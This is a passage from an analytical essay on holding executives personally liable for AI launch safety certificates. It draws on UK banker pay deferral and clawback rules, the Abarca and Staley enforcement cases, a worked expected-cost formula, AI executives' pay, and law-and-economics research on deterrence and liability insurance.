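| 1 | £600,000 | £400,000 | £351,000 | £649,000 |
| 2 | £600,000 | £400,000 | £234,000 | £766,000 |
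| 3 | £480,000 | £520,000 | £117,000 | £883,000 |
| 4 | £360,000 | £640,000 | £0 | £1,000,000 |
| 5 | £240,000 | £760,000 | £0 | £1,000,000 |
| 6 | £120,000 | £880,000 | £0 | £1,000,000 |

The clawback period ends on the seventh anniversary under both versions, unless the bank has extended it to ten years. It can do that for a senior manager if it or a regulator has already opened an investigation.

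The whole £1 million is at risk for seven years under either version, but under the new rules the executive has been paid all of it after four. A manager who receives the same bonus every year would have a total of £3 million withheld just after each new award under the old rules, and £1.17 million under the new ones.

A bank can also now pay more of the award in cash on the first day. The old rules required shares in both the immediate and withheld parts, so the manager received £200,000 in cash up front. If the bank now pays the withheld part entirely in shares, it can pay up to £500,000 in cash up front.

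### What allows a bank to cancel or recover pay

None of this depends on a restatement. The PRA Rulebook tells banks to reduce withheld pay in at least three situations:

- There is reasonable evidence of misbehaviour or material error by the employee.
- The bank or the employee's business unit suffers a material downturn in its financial performance.
- The bank or the unit suffers a material failure of risk management.

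The first and third also require the bank to make "all reasonable efforts" to recover an appropriate amount of pay it has already given out, even from someone who has left. A downturn alone isn't enough for a clawback.

In the earlier power-grid example, rules like the UK's would put the chief executive's $3 million bonus and $10 million share award at risk even though the company's accounts were accurate. The rules would not apply to the $20 million profit from selling shares the executive already owned, unless the company had awarded those shares as variable pay within the clawback period.

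A bank also needs only "reasonable evidence" to cut a bonus, which is a much lower standard than the final court ruling that Dole's insurers needed. A settlement without findings therefore doesn't protect the executive's bonus. The PRA expects banks to consider cuts for serious failures of risk management even when they cause no loss, so a signer who skipped a safety review could lose pay even if the model never harmed anyone.

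Pay cuts can extend beyond the person who made the mistake. The PRA expects banks to consider cuts for people who should have known about a failure and didn't act, and for senior staff who were only indirectly responsible. Since the reform, banks must also set criteria covering people whose role or seniority makes it reasonable to hold them responsible. But when someone meets the criteria, the bank only has to "consider" a cut.

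Some respondents to the consultation asked what "reasonable" meant here. The PRA declined to add guidance because it wanted banks to keep their discretion. A bank may also weigh how closely a person was involved, so two banks could treat the same honest mistake differently.

Two further expectations matter when misconduct takes years to emerge. A bank should freeze all unvested awards of anyone under an investigation that could lead to a cut. It may also cut awards from years unrelated to the misconduct, so an executive who signs a false certificate in 2027 could lose a bonus for 2025.

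### Whether four years is long enough

The regulators based the four-year period partly on how long bad decisions at banks had taken to come to light. The PRA found that 70 percent of the adverse outcomes of risk-taking in recent years emerged within four years, but fewer than half within three. One respondent had asked for a three-year period, and another sent conflicting data from selected firms, where many problems had emerged within three years.

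Its figures are a good argument against a three-year deferral but a much weaker one against the old seven years, which would have covered some of the remaining 30 percent of problems. Paying in yearly instalments also reduces the protection within the four years, because more than half of the problems emerged more than three years after the decision, when a bank will typically have paid at least two of the four instalments. The regulators accepted that more problems might emerge after the deferral ended, but thought that freezing awards and cutting pay from other years would limit the damage.

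They also wanted UK banks to compete more easily for staff with banks in countries that have shorter deferral periods. They reasoned that if bonuses became more attractive, banks might pay more in bonuses and less in salary, which would put a larger share of pay at risk. Sam Woods, who runs the PRA, said the changes would cut red tape without encouraging the reckless pay structures that contributed to the 2008 crisis, according to FStech's *Bank of England halves banker bonus deferral to four years*.

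The twenty responses to the consultation were mostly favourable, although one warned that shorter deferral should not encourage risk-taking at the expense of a company's long-term health. Jeremy Irving, a lawyer at Browne Jacobson, said in Financial Reporter's *FCA and PRA halve banker bonus deferral periods* that the regulators were adjusting their appetite for risk after long pressure from successive governments. ISS's *October 2025 UK Bankers’ Remuneration Rules Update* (2025) described the shorter deferral as a shift towards making London more competitive.

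Before copying the four-year period, a drafter should ask how long it would take to discover that an AI launch certificate was false. Users might notice within days that a model is dangerous, but a hidden flaw could go undetected until an attacker exploited it.

### The ban on hedging and insurance

An executive could defeat deferral by paying someone else to bear the risk of a pay cut. The PRA Rulebook therefore requires banks to have employees promise not to use personal hedging, or insurance connected with their pay or liability, to undermine the effect of the pay rules. Hedging means making a second financial deal that pays out when the first one loses money. The PRA's example is a third party who agrees to pay an employee sums linked to the cuts in the employee's pay.

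The UK ban on bank employees buying insurance to protect their pay is stricter than Rule 10D-1, which lets executives buy their own. Banks must maintain arrangements to make sure that employees keep their promises not to buy it, but the ban is still hard to enforce because a private contract does not appear in the bank's records.

Employers can also undo a cut, for instance with a generous leaving payment. UK banks must design leaving payments so that they don't reward failure or misconduct. At those with more than £50 billion of assets, a contract term that breaks the deferral rules is void, and the bank must try to recover anything it paid under it.

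Changing jobs would otherwise be another way to avoid a cut to deferred pay. A banker who resigns may lose unvested awards, which the new employer often replaces with a payment called a buy-out. The new bank's contract must allow it to reduce or recover the buy-out. If the old bank later decides that it would have cut the original award, the new bank has to make the same cut. This works only when both employers are subject to the rules.

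### A signed statement before a launch: Carlos Abarca

Cutting the right person's pay is easier when everyone knows in advance who is responsible. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began for banks in 2016, requires a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. If something goes wrong in a manager's area, the regulator asks whether the manager took reasonable steps to prevent it, and doesn't have to prove that the manager knew about the problem.

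Carlos Abarca's case shows how this works for a launch. As chief information officer of TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, Abarca was responsible for moving it to a new computer system. A sister company, SABIS, built the system with help from many outside suppliers. Shortly before the switch in April 2018, Abarca signed an attestation for TSB's board stating that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied the board could rely on SABIS's written confirmation.

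That confirmation rested partly on what the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) calls "forward looking statements of good intention or expectations" from the suppliers. Abarca had not checked whether SABIS had examined these statements critically, and the board's papers did not include the letter. After the switch, failures affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve them.

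In April 2023 the PRA fined Abarca £116,600, or 15 percent of his annual income of £777,356.86, and reduced the fine to £81,620 because he settled early. Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* (2023) describes this as the first enforcement action against a senior manager under the Senior Manager Conduct Rules. The PRA found that he had failed to take reasonable steps in supervising a supplier, but did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. His case therefore resembles that of a signer who doesn't check the evidence properly.

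Abarca's settlement also came with detailed published findings, unlike the American settlements that leave an executive's conduct undecided. But his fine equalled less than six weeks' income and came five years after the launch. On a four-year schedule, a bonus awarded just before the launch would have fully vested by then, unless TSB had frozen it. No forfeited pay appears in the PRA's calculation of the penalty.

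### A false statement to a regulator: Jes Staley

Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, lost far more in cancelled awards than in fines. In October 2019 he approved a letter in which Barclays told the FCA that he had not been close to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Emails later showed that he had called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025).

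Staley left in late 2021, and Barclays froze his unvested awards. Fortune (2022) reported that 16 percent of the variable pay he had been awarded since 2015 had vested, and almost 70 percent was still unvested. The old seven-year schedule is probably part of the reason, because a four-year schedule with yearly instalments would have paid out much more of his deferred bonuses by then.

In October 2023 the FCA published its decision that Staley had acted recklessly. Barclays announced the same day that he would lose awards worth £17.8 million. Barclays' *Findings of the Regulatory Decisions Committee* (2023) itemised them:

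- £14.3 million of long-term share awards that still depended on performance targets
- £1.4 million of long-term awards whose targets the bank had already assessed
- £2.1 million of deferred bonuses, which Barclays reduced to zero through malus

He also became ineligible for a 2021 bonus. The £17.8 million overstates his loss, because he might have missed some of the targets anyway. Barclays cancelled the awards while he was challenging the FCA's decision, 20 months before a tribunal ruled on it.

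The tribunal upheld the FCA's ban on Staley holding senior roles in financial services but reduced the proposed £1.8 million fine to £1.1 million, because Barclays had withheld deferred shares he might otherwise have received. The exact fine was £1,107,306.92, according to FX News Group's *FCA gives James Staley until August 6th to pay £1.1M fine*. Staley did not appeal. Because cancelling pay can lower a fine, a drafter who adds the two together may overestimate what a signer stands to lose.

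The regulators had already fined him in 2018 for how he responded to a whistleblower's letter. Barclays separately cut his 2016 bonus by £500,000, according to Financial Planning Today's *Barclays CEO package cut by £500k after whistleblowing fine*.

| Case | Fine | Pay cancelled by the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Staley, whistleblower (2018) | £642,430 | £500,000 |
| Staley, letter to the FCA (2023–2025) | £1,107,306.92 | £17.8 million at face value |
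| Abarca, TSB launch (2023) | £81,620 | None mentioned in the penalty calculation |

Malus didn't affect Staley's fixed pay. Kitco's *Barclays docks execs' pay by 1 million pounds over regulatory failures* (2023) reports that he received £2.3 million in salary and allowances for 2022, including £107,000 towards moving back to the United States, because his contract entitled him to them during his notice period. A company could therefore avoid the rules by paying its signer mostly in salary.

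### What would differ at an AI developer

Founders like Zuckerberg take almost no pay that could be deferred, and malus can't cancel shares they own outright. To put a founder at similar risk, a developer would have to make them set aside some of those shares after each launch and agree to forfeit them if the certificate proved false. A founder would still lose money if the share price fell, unless they had sold their shares before the truth came out.

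Other executives often receive shares that vest over about four years, a schedule similar to the UK system's, but usually on the condition that they stay in the job. Suppose a chief technology officer receives $48 million of shares that vest evenly over four years and signs a false certificate the same day. If the falsehood emerges 18 months later, $30 million is still unvested. The company can cancel that amount only if the award's terms allow it, and the threat of dismissal may not deter the officer much if a rival will replace the lost shares. No rule like the one on bankers' buy-outs applies to AI developers.

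The other $18 million has vested by then, and the officer may have turned it into cash. Some private AI developers arrange for staff to sell shares to investors, so a signer doesn't have to wait for the company to go public. A UK bank would have made the officer keep any shares it paid immediately for at least a year. Anyone assessing a signer's exposure therefore needs to know the award's total value, its vesting dates, the terms for cancelling it and the dates of any planned share sales.

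The biggest difference is that no AI regulator supervises developers' pay. The PRA can ask a bank to show how it calculated each cut, and the largest banks can't enforce a contract that breaks the deferral rules. An AI developer's board usually makes these decisions unsupervised, and it may have approved the launch itself. Barclays suspended Staley's awards while regulators investigated, and cancelled them only after studying the FCA's detailed findings. If nobody outside an AI developer investigates, a signer's shares could vest on schedule.

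## Calculating what the signature costs: a worked example

The indemnity, the insurance policy and the pay rules each affect a different part of the signer's bill. One formula combines them:

**C = p × (fF + sS + dD + W)**

C is the certificate's net expected cost, meaning the average loss that a signer should expect from signing a false one. The other symbols are:

- **p**, the probability of enforcement: the chance that the falsehood comes out and a regulator or plaintiff obtains a payment for it
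- **F**, the fine
- **S**, the settlement or damages
- **D**, the cost of the signer's legal defence
- **f, s and d**, the fractions of those three bills that the signer still bears after the company and insurers have paid (0 if they pay everything, 1 if they pay nothing)
- **W**, the pay that the signer loses, whether the company cancels it or takes it back, minus anything the company gives the signer to make up for it

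A loss belongs in the formula only if it would not have happened without the certificate. If customers would have sued the executive over the launch anyway, the settlement is not a cost of signing.

Prison, a ban from office and damage to reputation go on a separate list, because putting a price on them would make the total look more exact than it is.

A signer who cares only about money compares C with G, the personal gain from the launch that the false certificate makes possible. Dividing G by p gives the loss that would cancel the gain.

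### An invented launch

Suppose the chief technology officer of a Delaware AI developer wants to release a model before a rival does. The safety tests are unfinished, but the officer certifies that the model has passed them. The company, the officer and all these figures are invented:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Chance of enforcement | 10 percent |
| Fine | $5 million |
| Settlement with customers who lost money | $40 million |
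| Legal costs | $10 million |
| Incentive pay the officer has recently received | $30 million |
| Unvested share awards | $60 million |
| Officer's gain from launching early | $50 million |

The fine, settlement and legal costs total $55 million, so at a 10 percent probability the gross expected cost is $5.5 million. A legislator reading the statute might think this a modest but real deterrent.

Now suppose the officer has ordinary indemnity and insurance, and the case settles without findings. The company and its insurer pay all three bills, so f, s and d are zero. The accounts were accurate, so there is no restatement and the officer keeps the $30 million. The $60 million vests on schedule because the officer still has the job. W and the net expected cost are therefore also zero.

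At a 10 percent chance of enforcement, the officer would need to risk losing $500 million to offset the $50 million gain. The bills and pay in the table total only $145 million. Even if the officer had to pay every bill and give up all the pay, the expected cost would be $14.5 million, less than a third of the gain.

### A proven lie and a bankrupt company

Suppose instead that the case goes to trial and the court finds that the officer lied deliberately. The officer has to pay the whole $55 million. The company also dismisses the officer, who loses the $60 million of unvested awards. The officer keeps the $30 million unless the company has its own clawback policy that covers misconduct. The total loss is $115 million, which at a 10 percent chance is an expected cost of $11.5 million.

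That figure is too high for most signers because it assumes that every enforced case ends in a finding of fraud. If one in five did and the rest settled, the chance of losing the $115 million would be 2 percent and the expected cost would be $2.3 million. An officer who knows the certificate was false has the strongest reason to settle.

The officer's loss also depends on who proves the lie. If the regulator proves it but the customers settle, the insurer may still have to pay the customers' $40 million under a policy like Dole's. That would reduce the officer's loss to about $75 million.

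At an insolvent company, the officer depends on insurance. Suppose other executives have used up all but $20 million of the policy. If the case settles, the officer pays $35 million of the $55 million total, an expected cost of $3.5 million. If the policy has a broad AI exclusion, the officer pays the full $55 million.

The unvested shares, once worth $60 million, are now worthless, but that loss is not a cost of signing if the accident would have bankrupted the company anyway. Insolvency can therefore reduce the extra cost of a proven lie, because the company has no valuable awards left to cancel.

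| Situation | Bills the officer pays | Pay lost | Total | Expected cost at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement, solvent company | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Settlement, insolvent company, $20 million of insurance left | $35 million | $0 | $35 million | $3.5 million |
| Lie proved at trial, insolvent company | $55 million | $0 | $55 million | $5.5 million |
| Lie proved at trial, solvent company | $55 million | $60 million | $115 million | $11.5 million |
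| Officer pays every bill and loses all the pay | $55 million | $90 million | $145 million | $14.5 million |

The officer comes out ahead in every row, by at least $35 million on average.

### Which assumption matters most

The reimbursed fractions matter most at first. As long as the company and insurers pay everything, neither a larger fine nor better enforcement raises the executive's net cost, because the executive loses nothing even if a penalty is certain.

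Once the signer does have something to lose, the result depends on the probability of enforcement and the size of the gain. This table gives the loss that would offset the gain in each case:

| Chance of enforcement | Gain of $5 million | Gain of $50 million | Gain of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $500 million | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| 10 percent | $50 million | $500 million | $5 billion |
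| 50 percent | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |

The officer in the example could lose at most $145 million, which is enough in only three of the nine cases. For that loss to offset the $50 million gain, the chance of enforcement would have to be about 34 percent or more.

Doubling the probability has the same effect as halving the gain, but the probability can't go above 100 percent and the gain has no upper limit. If launching early were worth more than $145 million to this officer, the money at stake wouldn't deter them even if enforcement were certain.

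The 10 percent is a guess, because no executive has yet signed a certificate under a law like SB 1047 and there is no record to estimate it from. The deterrent depends on the signer's own estimate, which may be far too low. Delay reduces the deterrent further. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a $145 million loss five years from now is equivalent to about $114 million today.

### What real AI executives have at stake

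The invented $50 million gain is small for the founder of a leading AI developer. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds about 240.6 million shares. Anthropic is now listed on Nasdaq, which brings its executives under Rule 10D-1. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reported that the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, so Amodei's holding was worth about $23.4 billion. An early launch that added 21 cents to the share price would increase the value of his holding by about $50 million.

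Elon Musk would gain $50 million if SpaceX's share price rose by about one cent. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in May that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). He would gain $50 million if OpenAI's value rose by less than 0.2 percent.

The sums that a company could cancel or take back are often much smaller than these holdings:

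| Executive | Annual pay | Shares already owned | Awards not yet earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | $54,080 | About $643 billion | Up to $760 billion if he meets every target |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | $18 million | About $23.4 billion | At most $167 million from 2025, plus awards made in 2026 |
| Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX | $85.8 million | About $1.7 billion | About $328 million from one grant in October 2025 |
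| Sam Altman, OpenAI | About $76,000 | None in OpenAI | None in OpenAI |

The SpaceX share values use the $135 offering price in the company's prospectus, and the Anthropic share values use the first-day closing price. The pay figures for Musk, Amodei and Shotwell are for 2025. Amodei's unearned awards come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), Musk's from Bloomberg's *Musk Could Earn $760 Billion From His SpaceX Pay Packages* (2026), and Altman's salary from NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*.

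Annual pay is a poor guide to what a signer could lose. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made $18 million in 2025* (2026) compares top executives at AI-focused companies, whose pay for the year ranged from Musk's $54,080 to $627.5 million for Clayton Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives. Zuckerberg's $1 salary is typical of founders, who can live off the shares they already own, according to Courtney Yu of Equilar, a pay research company.

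For Musk, W is close to zero. SpaceX pays him no bonus. To earn his largest award in full, he would have to establish a colony of a million people on Mars and raise the company's market value to $7.5 trillion, so he probably doesn't treat it as money he already has. The company would also struggle to dismiss him, because only holders of its Class B shares can remove him from the board and his leadership posts, and he holds nearly all of those shares.

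Altman also has almost no pay to lose, but without OpenAI shares he doesn't profit directly when a launch raises the company's value. His wealth comes largely from outside investments, so his G could be small too, and the formula is little help in predicting whether he would sign.

Executives without a founder's stake can have far more to lose relative to their wealth. Shotwell, SpaceX's president, received options in October 2025 that vest between September 2027 and September 2031, only if she stays in the job. She has no severance agreement. An executive with the same grant who lost the job over a false certificate next year would forfeit the entire $328 million. At a 10 percent chance of enforcement, the expected cost is about $33 million, six times the gross cost of the fine, settlement and legal bills in the invented case.

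Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, received $720,250 in 2025, but he joined in 2024 with options on 14 million shares at $1.30 each, according to Financial Express. Under the published vesting schedule, about 5 million of those options were still unvested at the end of November 2026, worth roughly $475 million at the first-day closing price. A finance chief is unlikely to certify a model, but a senior technical hire could have a similar grant.

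Severance terms can protect awards like these. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its co-founders up to two years' salary, and Rao one year's, if they leave in specified circumstances, and to let some of their share awards vest early, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* (2026). Severance agreements usually exclude people dismissed for serious misconduct. But a board that wants a quiet departure may avoid alleging misconduct, and the signer could then keep awards that the formula counts as lost.

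Pay can also increase the temptation to launch. Outlook Business' *Alphabet Proposes $692Mn Pay Package for Sundar Pichai* (2026) reports that Alphabet's chief executive will receive shares in Waymo, its driverless-car company, with a target value of $130 million. The payout can double, depending on Waymo's valuation after three years. If certifying a product early raised such an award from its target to its maximum, the executive would gain $130 million. At a 10 percent chance of enforcement, the loss would have to be $1.3 billion to offset that gain.

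### Why a fall in the signer's own shares doesn't count

The money a founder would lose on shares after an accident isn't part of what the certificate costs, because the loss would be the same if no law required a certificate. If an accident cut Anthropic's share price by 20 percent, Amodei's holding would lose about $4.7 billion, far more than any fine in the example. Having billions at risk is a good reason to think that founders care about accidents, with or without a certificate.

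The risk that an accident will lower the share price belongs in G, the executive's expected net gain from launching early, rather than in the cost of signing. If an early launch would add $80 million to an executive's wealth but also carries an expected loss of $30 million from a possible accident, G is $50 million. The invented case assumes that the officer has already subtracted this loss. Counting it again as a cost of signing would make the certificate look like a much stronger deterrent than it is.

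One exception is that the shares may fall further when investors learn that an executive lied, and that extra fall is a cost of signing. For a founder, it could be larger than every official penalty. If the lie took another 1 percent off Anthropic's share price, Amodei's holding would lose about $234 million. At a 10 percent chance, the expected cost would be $23 million, compared with $14.5 million for everything the invented officer could lose.

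Such an effect would be hard to measure, because the accident and the lie might become public in the same week. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $97.17, which cut the value of Amodei's holding by about $3.4 billion. With swings that large, nobody could confidently attribute a 1 percent fall to a certificate.

The founder might not bear all of the loss personally. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity in the company to charity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. If Amodei counts only the remaining 20 percent as his own, the extra 1 percent costs him about $47 million, though he may care just as much about what the charities lose.

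### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives a dollar the same weight no matter who gains or loses it. A hired executive whose savings are all in company shares might refuse a 10 percent chance of ruin even if the average payoff looks generous. A founder with $20 billion would barely notice a $145 million loss or a $50 million gain. The formula also omits other reasons such a founder may have for launching early, like beating a rival or shaping the technology.

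The difference matters most for prison. Applied mechanically, the formula implies that a 1 percent chance of prison offsets a $50 million gain only if the signer would pay $5 billion to avoid prison. But few billionaires would accept even a 1 percent chance of prison for money that wouldn't change their lives. A credible threat of prison could therefore deter a founder whom no realistic fine would. The threat is hard to make credible, though, because prosecutors have to prove what the signer knew.

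The harm a ban would do to an executive's career can be partly priced. If a ten-year ban stopped an executive from earning $10 million a year, it would cost them $100 million before discounting, and a 10 percent chance of such a ban would add $10 million to the expected cost. A banned founder would keep their shares but lose control of the company. For someone like Musk, whom the other shareholders can't remove, a ban might be the only penalty that threatens his position.

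Litigation is also a strain, even for people who win and whose companies pay their lawyers. Musk sued Altman and Brockman in 2024 over OpenAI's change from a non-profit to a for-profit business. He sought $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, as well as changes to OpenAI's leadership, according to The Indian Express's *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*. Musk himself testified for more than seven hours over three days.

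At the trial, Musk's lawyer questioned Brockman about a private 2017 journal entry in which he had wondered what would take him to $1 billion (Daily Tribune, *Brockman reveals nearly $30-billion stake in OpenAI amid Musk lawsuit*, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers said in a filing that Musk had texted Brockman two days before the trial began, warning that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". The judge did not admit the messages as evidence. The jury rejected Musk's case (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but Brockman's journal entry was already public.

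At the trial, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). When asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. This is one witness's account, in a case about OpenAI's corporate structure, and Altman remains chief executive. If an executive in a similar dispute had signed a launch certificate, they would have to explain that document as well as a conversation that two people remember differently.

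## Does exposure left with executives change what they do?

The worked example assumed that a signer weighs the expected cost of a false certificate against the gain from launching. Economists have long analysed lawbreaking this way, and some have tested whether executives behave as the theory predicts. Nobody has tested this for launch certificates, so the nearest evidence comes from takeovers, company accounts and banks.

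### When a penalty outweighs the gain

In Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a person breaks the law if doing so offers more expected utility than the best lawful alternative. Utility here means how much the person values their wealth. Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as:

**EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)**

Y is what the offender has if not caught, f is the punishment in money terms and p is the chance of conviction. If the offender values every dollar equally, the rule reduces to the one in the worked example, where the executive signs falsely if the gain exceeds p × f.

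Most people's dislike of a loss grows faster than the loss itself. Suppose an executive would have $10 million after a dishonest launch, faces a 10 percent chance of a $4 million penalty, and values wealth by its square root (a common way to model dislike of risk). Doubling either the probability or the penalty raises the average loss to $800,000. But this executive would find the doubled probability as bad as losing about $880,000 for certain, and the doubled penalty as bad as losing about $1.08 million for certain.

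Becker showed that people who dislike risk respond more to a larger penalty than to an equal percentage increase in the chance of conviction, and that people who enjoy risk do the opposite. He cited studies of seven serious crimes, including robbery and car theft, in which the chance of conviction usually mattered more than the size of the penalty. Those offenders may have little in common with a salaried technology officer.

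A legislature might prefer a small chance of an enormous fine because raising a fine costs almost nothing, while raising the chance of conviction takes money for investigators and courts. This saves money only if the signer can pay the fine and nobody else pays it for them.

### Penalties larger than the signer's wealth

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability for harm they cause the same as a $30,000 one, because they can't lose more than they have.

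In Shavell's model, taking care costs x and reduces p(x), the probability of an accident that causes a loss L. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. A risk-neutral person whose assets y are smaller than L can lose only y, so they minimise x + p(x)y instead. A signer with $10 million who could cause $1 billion of harm therefore takes care as if the harm were 1 percent of its true size.

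The same logic applies to the company. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. An AI developer that could cause more harm than it can pay for has a similar incentive to take too much risk, however well it controls its staff.

Insurance can make people more or less careful. If insurers can observe how careful someone is and set premiums accordingly, insured people take the right amount of care, and banning the insurance would make them less careful. If insurers can't observe this, insurance weakens people's incentive to be careful, and a ban would probably increase care. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) reaches a similar conclusion about laws that require insurance.

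An insurer can check whether a developer ran a test much more easily than whether its chief technology officer read the results sceptically. Even if the insurer is well informed, the company usually pays the premium, so an increase affects the signer only if the company puts pressure on them in response.

### Why a company may be unable to discipline its own staff

A company that has to pay for accidents already has a reason to make its employees careful. Polinsky and Shavell's *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (1993) argues that the state may still need to punish employees directly, because a company has limited ways to penalize them. It can dismiss them, but they can find other jobs, and suing them works only if it can locate their assets. The state can threaten to imprison people who don't pay a fine, which gives them a strong reason to find the money.

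In the paper's example, an accident would cause $500,000 of harm. The chance of an accident is 4 percent if the employee is careless and 1 percent if the employee takes care. Taking care costs the employee $2,000 and reduces expected harm by $15,000, so it is clearly worthwhile. To accept the job, the employee must expect to earn $30,000 a year after the cost of care. The harshest penalty the company can impose after an accident is withholding the year's wages.

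| | No fine | $100,000 fine after an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Wage offered to attract a careful employee | $32,323 | $33,333 |
| Employee's expected income with care, after its cost | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Employee's expected income without care | $31,030 | $28,000 |
| What the employee does | Skips the care | Takes care |
| Company's expected cost per employee, including harm | $50,000 | $38,000 |

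Taking care reduces the chance of an accident by three percentage points, so the employee does it only if an accident would cost them at least about $66,700. Withheld wages alone would cost them much less than that, but withheld wages and the fine together would cost them more.

The company pays the employee about $1,000 a year more to compensate for the risk of the fine, but it still saves money because accidents become rarer. The employee still has an incentive to take care, because the wage is the same whether they are careful or not, and an accident still costs them $100,000. Reimbursing the fine afterwards would remove that incentive. A rise in executives' pay after a new penalty therefore doesn't, by itself, show that the penalty has failed.

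Polinsky and Shavell still think that employees should be free to buy insurance or accept an indemnity, provided that the employee's and company's liabilities add up to the full harm, because a company that bears the rest of the harm will consider whether its indemnity makes staff careless. This is a good argument against banning indemnity for ordinary accidents at a rich developer. It fails when a catastrophe would cost more than the developer owns, or when the developer is legally liable for much less than the harm, because the company then has too little reason to keep the signer exposed to personal loss.

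They also favour punishing employees only for failing to take proper care. In the example, the employee would then need to face a loss of only $50,000, because being careful would remove the whole 4 percent risk of punishment rather than three-quarters of it. Both papers find that fault-based rules have this advantage. But if courts make mistakes, employees may take too much care or avoid worthwhile work, and courts would probably make more mistakes about AI testing than about familiar kinds of accident.

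### How boards can undo a pay rule

Polinsky and Shavell assume that the company wants its employees to be careful. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp's *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022) considers bank shareholders who write a contract that encourages the manager to take too little care, because they expect the government to cover some of the losses if the bank fails. A rule that delays bonuses doesn't change what these shareholders want, and they can still adjust any part of the contract that the rule doesn't cover.

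Even if the rest of the contract stayed the same, delaying the bonus longer would have two opposite effects. Bad decisions would have more time to come to light, so the bonus would depend more closely on how well the manager controlled risk. But the bonus would be worth less to an impatient manager, who might also lose it through bad luck.

Hoffmann and colleagues treat a deferral rule as a tax on whatever behaviour it makes more expensive to reward. Suppose the cheapest way for a board to encourage carelessness is a bonus paid after one year, and the cheapest way to encourage care is one paid after three years. A three-year minimum deferral makes only carelessness more expensive to reward, so the board has a reason to pay for more care. A ten-year minimum makes both more expensive. Careful work generally needs a larger bonus, which costs more to delay, so a strict enough rule leads the board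 to pay for less care than it did before the rule.

In the model, deferring pay for a very long time always backfires. Moderate deferral reliably helps only when managers have good job offers elsewhere. Otherwise, its effect depends on how quickly information about their decisions arrives. Senior AI staff usually have good outside offers, so the result is mildly encouraging for a launch certificate law.

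Adding malus to the delayed bonus makes no difference in the model, because the board would already have made the bonus depend on the bank's survival. But if the delay is too long, a board competing for managers replaces part of the bonus with salary that doesn't depend on results. Extending the clawback to salary can prevent this when managers' outside offers are good enough. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that a rise in up-front wages after a new rule would indicate that the rule is too strict.

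This paper is theoretical, and its bank either fails publicly or survives, whereas a dangerous AI model can stay on sale for years without anyone noticing the flaw. The theory is still a reason to check the evidence for whether boards respond to a new rule by changing the executive's work or only the pay package.

### Executives with more insurance

Most American companies don't have to disclose their executives' insurance, so researchers have relied on private data or on data from Canada, where listed companies must publish it. Chalmers, Dann and Harford's *Managerial Opportunism?* (2002) used confidential data on 72 companies that went public between 1992 and 1996. Shares in the companies that bought more cover performed worse over the next three years.

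That doesn't mean insurance made the managers careless, because managers who knew their shares were overpriced may have expected lawsuits and bought more cover beforehand. The researchers set out to test this explanation. The sample is also small and covers only companies going public.

Lin, Officer and Zou, in *Directors’ and officers’ liability insurance and acquisition outcomes*, studied 709 takeovers by 278 Canadian companies between 2002 and 2008. Any insurance the executives had was already in place when they decided to buy. About 72 percent of the buyers had executive insurance, with an average personal limit of C$46.5 million.

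The researchers measured how far each buyer's shares rose or fell in the five days around the announcement, compared with what the market's movements would predict. Buyers without insurance gained 1.42 percent on average, and insured buyers gained 0.32 percent. For a company worth C$1 billion, the difference is C$11 million. In the roughly 160 deals where the researchers could measure the premium over the target's earlier share price, insured buyers paid 47.6 percent and uninsured buyers paid 22.9 percent.

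Lin and colleagues also found that returns were lower when companies had more cover relative to their size. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure went with a return 1.25 to 1.45 percentage points lower, after accounting for features of the deal and the buyer. The relationship remained when they added measures of managers' quality, competition and share ownership.

These findings could also arise because worse managers buy more insurance. To account for this, Lin and colleagues predicted each company's cover from what other companies in its industry bought, on the assumption that an industry's insurance habits should affect a company's cover but not directly affect the quality of its takeovers. The result held, but the assumption is debatable, because an industry with many lawsuits might buy more insurance and also make worse deals for other reasons.

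Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that the uninsured directors may have been too cautious. Directors who fear paying personally for a failed takeover might reject deals that would have been modestly profitable. The deals they did approve would then look better on average, even though shareholders lost the profits from the rejected ones. The results suggest a possible drawback of insurance, but can't show whether insurance raises or lowers company value overall.

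According to Lin and colleagues, Chung and Wynn (2008) found that companies with more legal liability cover used less conservative accounting, which generally means they were slower to recognise bad news. This is closer to signing a false safety certificate than a bad takeover is, but the same selection problem applies, because a company that intends to report aggressively has more reason to insure.

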